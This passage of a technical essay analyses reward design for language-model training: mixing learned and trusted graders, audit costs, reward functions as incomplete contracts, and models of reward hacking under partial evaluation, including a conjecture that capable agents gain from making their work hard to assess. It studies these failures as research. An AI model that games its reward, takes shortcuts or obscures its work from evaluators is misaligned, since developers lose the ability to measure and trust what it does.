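In contract theory the principal wants λ to be small because every unit of λ costs her money. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps this cost in a sequential setting, such as an online platform that pays people to create content. The platform's value is its reward minus its payments, so it looks for the cheapest contract that produces each behaviour it wants. Fine-tuning has no such payments, so a reward of 5 costs a developer no more than a reward of 1. The translated bound also keeps falling until λ reaches 1.

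Developers hold λ below 1 for other reasons. One is narrowness, as in the South African example, and another is the price of grading. Random audits of a share λ of the responses produce the mixture on average. Let k be the cost of grading every response, in units of reward. The sum of the largest loss and the grading cost is then

ε(1 − λ)/λ + kλ,

which is smallest at λ = √(ε/k), as long as ε is below k. The square root returns, but with the price of an expert's time in place of the principal's payoff. For ε = 0.01, the best weight is 0.1 if k = 1 and 0.5 if k = 0.04.

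Developers can also choose the weight separately from the share of responses they audit, q. With the reward r̂ + (λZ/q)(g − r̂), where Z is 1 in an audit and 0 otherwise, the average is still the mixture. The standard deviation for a given response is

λ · √((1 − q)/q) · |g − r̂|.

For response C at q = 0.01, the standard deviation of the noise is about 5 with λ = 0.1 and about 45 with λ = 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 1 therefore takes about 25 copies of C with λ = 0.1 and about 2,000 with λ = 0.9. Putting more weight on g doesn't require more audits per response, but it does require more responses to distinguish the signal from the noise.

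### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Economists had reasons to expect flawed reward functions before anyone applied the lemma to rewards. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function with a contract that can't cover every contingency. Contracts have gaps because nobody thinks of everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, because designers overlook side effects, engineering takes time, and nobody yet knows how to make a system learn certain goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conclude that designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of waiting for a complete one.

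Their reading of the economic advice to "sell the firm to the agent" comes close to the mixture, but it specifies no weight and offers no guarantee. For an AI system, the advice would mean handing over people's true utility function. Since nobody can write that function down, they suggest adding information about a task's wider results to its narrow reward. A system that tags photographs for a social network might also earn reward for the network's size or lose reward for bad publicity. Most of these measures are noisy, slow and open to manipulation, so they would make poor trusted graders by the standard above.

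The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong pay for a measurable task draws effort away from tasks that nobody can measure. A fixed salary can therefore be better for a teacher than pay based on test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise argue that it can be right to weaken an easily measured reward or leave it out. The decline in true reward beyond λ = 0.53 on the South African prompt is a small example of this problem, because g measures correctness perfectly but does not measure helpfulness.

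They also identify a difference that counts against the analogy. Law, custom and conscience fill the gaps in a human worker's contract, but not in a robot's reward. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. She walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot with the same reward knocks the vase over. A language model has read a great deal about vases and may well know not to knock one over, but reinforcement learning trains it to raise its score, and only the reward network's extrapolation fills the gaps in a learned reward.

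### When evaluation misses part of the work

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn Holmström and Milgrom's argument into a model of AI training. Work has N dimensions of quality, and the evaluator measures only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. Its behaviour reflects a mixture of the evaluator's weights and the true ones. With λ as the share of the true objective (their own λ is the other share), the weight on dimension i is

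- (1 − λ)r_i + λw_i if the evaluator measures it
- λw_i if it doesn't

where r_i is the evaluator's weight and w_i the true one. Compared with the true weights, the unmeasured dimensions always come off worst. The paper proves that the agent puts too little effort into them at every λ strictly between 0 and 1, provided that returns to effort diminish and every dimension gets some effort.

So there is no clean threshold here, unlike in the two-response case. An agent that can divide its effort finely shifts a little of it whenever the weights are a little wrong. But the size of the loss matters too. Take two dimensions with equal true weights of 1, one of them unmeasured, with quality equal to the square root of effort and a total effort of 1. The evaluator gives the measured dimension its correct weight:

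| λ | Effort on the unmeasured dimension (ideal: 50%) | Loss of value (best possible: 1.41) | Loss allowed by the translated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Distortion is inevitable in this example, but it is negligible at λ = 0.9. The translated bound applies here because it holds whether the policy's choices are discrete or continuous.

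The claim that distortion is inevitable also depends on the assumption that the evaluator gives some dimensions of quality no weight. This is plausible for most real evaluators, but it doesn't follow from the number of outputs a reward model has. Wang and Huang argue that a reward model with a single output measures only one dimension of quality, however large its network is, and so leaves nearly everything else uncontrolled. But the true objective in their model is also a single number, and a score equal to it would cause no distortion.

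The paper's second result concerns agents that use tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator that covers two dimensions per tool would measure 36% of them in the first case and 4% in the second. The count doesn't weight dimensions by importance, and many interactions may hardly matter. Still, it seems right that evaluators cover a smaller share of quality as tools are added, and this applies to trusted graders as much as to learned ones. The paper also conjectures, without a complete proof, that a sufficiently capable agent gains more from making its work hard to assess than from improving it. It reports no experiments.

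### Why the true reward may not be the best one to train on

With λ = 1 and a perfect grader, the translated bound gives a loss of zero in r − c. Wang, Lin and colleagues show that the result can still be poor for a user who cares only about r. In their example, a model initially gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. Training on exactly those values with β = 1 raises the neutral share only to 23%, and the user's average value is 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the neutral share to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

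The two results don't conflict. After subtracting the KL penalty, the honest reward gives 1.16 and the exaggerated one 0.69, so the honest reward is better by the measure the bound uses. Whether it is better for the developer depends on what the penalty is for. If the penalty protects against errors in the reward, a developer with a perfect reward doesn't need it. With only two responses, tripling the lead from 1 to 3 has the same effect as dividing β by three.

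Wang, Lin and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other reacts. The developer chooses any reward between 0 and B, and the policy reacts with the exact solution for that reward. The researchers prove that, with more responses, the best reward is B for every response worth more than a threshold m and 0 for every response worth less, where m is the average value that the resulting policy achieves.

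The reward multiplies each response's probability by a factor w between 1 and exp(B/β), before normalization. If u is a response's value to the user, the policy's average value is E_ref[w · u]/E_ref[w]. If m is the highest average value that any w can achieve, then E_ref[w · (u − m)] is at most zero for every w and equals zero for the best one. The best w therefore maximizes this expectation, so it is as large as possible where u exceeds m and as small as possible where u is below m.

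The theorem assumes that the developer knows u. If the learned reward stands in for u, the limit B is the only protection. On the South African prompt at β = 0.5, the best threshold for r̂ with B = 1 rewards both responses B and C. The policy then gives response C only 0.2% of the time, and true reward is 0.88. With B = 5, the threshold rises to 4.8 and only response C is rewarded. The policy then gives response C 96% of the time, compared with 84% without reshaping.

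In tests with 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, the researchers used a smoothed version of the threshold to steer text as the models wrote it. This raised the average learned reward in all four settings. GPT-4 rated the results better than or tied with those of the unmodified methods in about 67% of comparisons. The researchers did not train the models, leaving that to future work.

A developer with a trusted grader g could combine the two ideas by using g to set the threshold so that no response that g fails can receive B. This would amount to a gate, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

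### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested the mixing lemma directly in language-model training. Such a test would need a learned reward with a known ε, a trusted grader, several mixing weights, and a measurement of the loss at each weight.

The experiments by Li and colleagues come closest, and their theory agrees with the two-response threshold. In their model with η = 0.1, the shortcut leads by 0.9 on the easy reward and trails by 0.9ρ on correctness, where ρ is the chance that a serious attempt is correct when it doesn't earn the easy reward. The threshold is then λ > 1/(1 + ρ), which is their condition w < ρ in other notation. However, a lead of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 is very far from a near-tie, so their results come from the range where the lemma's guarantee is weakest. The simple sum's failures there are little evidence about the effect of small errors in a good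 reward model.

They also conclude that no fixed weight is safe for every prompt, because ρ can be arbitrarily close to zero. But a policy that maximises the mixture loses almost no correctness by taking the shortcut on a prompt where serious attempts almost never succeed. Even if it takes the shortcut on many prompts, the translated bound limits its average loss over all prompts to 0.9(1 − λ)/λ, or 0.1 at λ = 0.9. The runs with the negative-answer reward suggest that standard GRPO does not guarantee this limit.

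*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses trusted scores in a related way, to choose the weights for combining several models when they generate text. It picks the weights that maximise average gold reward on a sample of prompts, and the gold reward never enters a training reward. For tasks such as math problems, the method may need only one reference answer per sampled prompt, because a program can compare any number of responses with it. That takes far less work than grading throughout a training run. But a few weights can correct only errors that many prompts share, and the best weights may not be finite, because gold reward sometimes keeps rising as the combined model approaches a single fixed answer.
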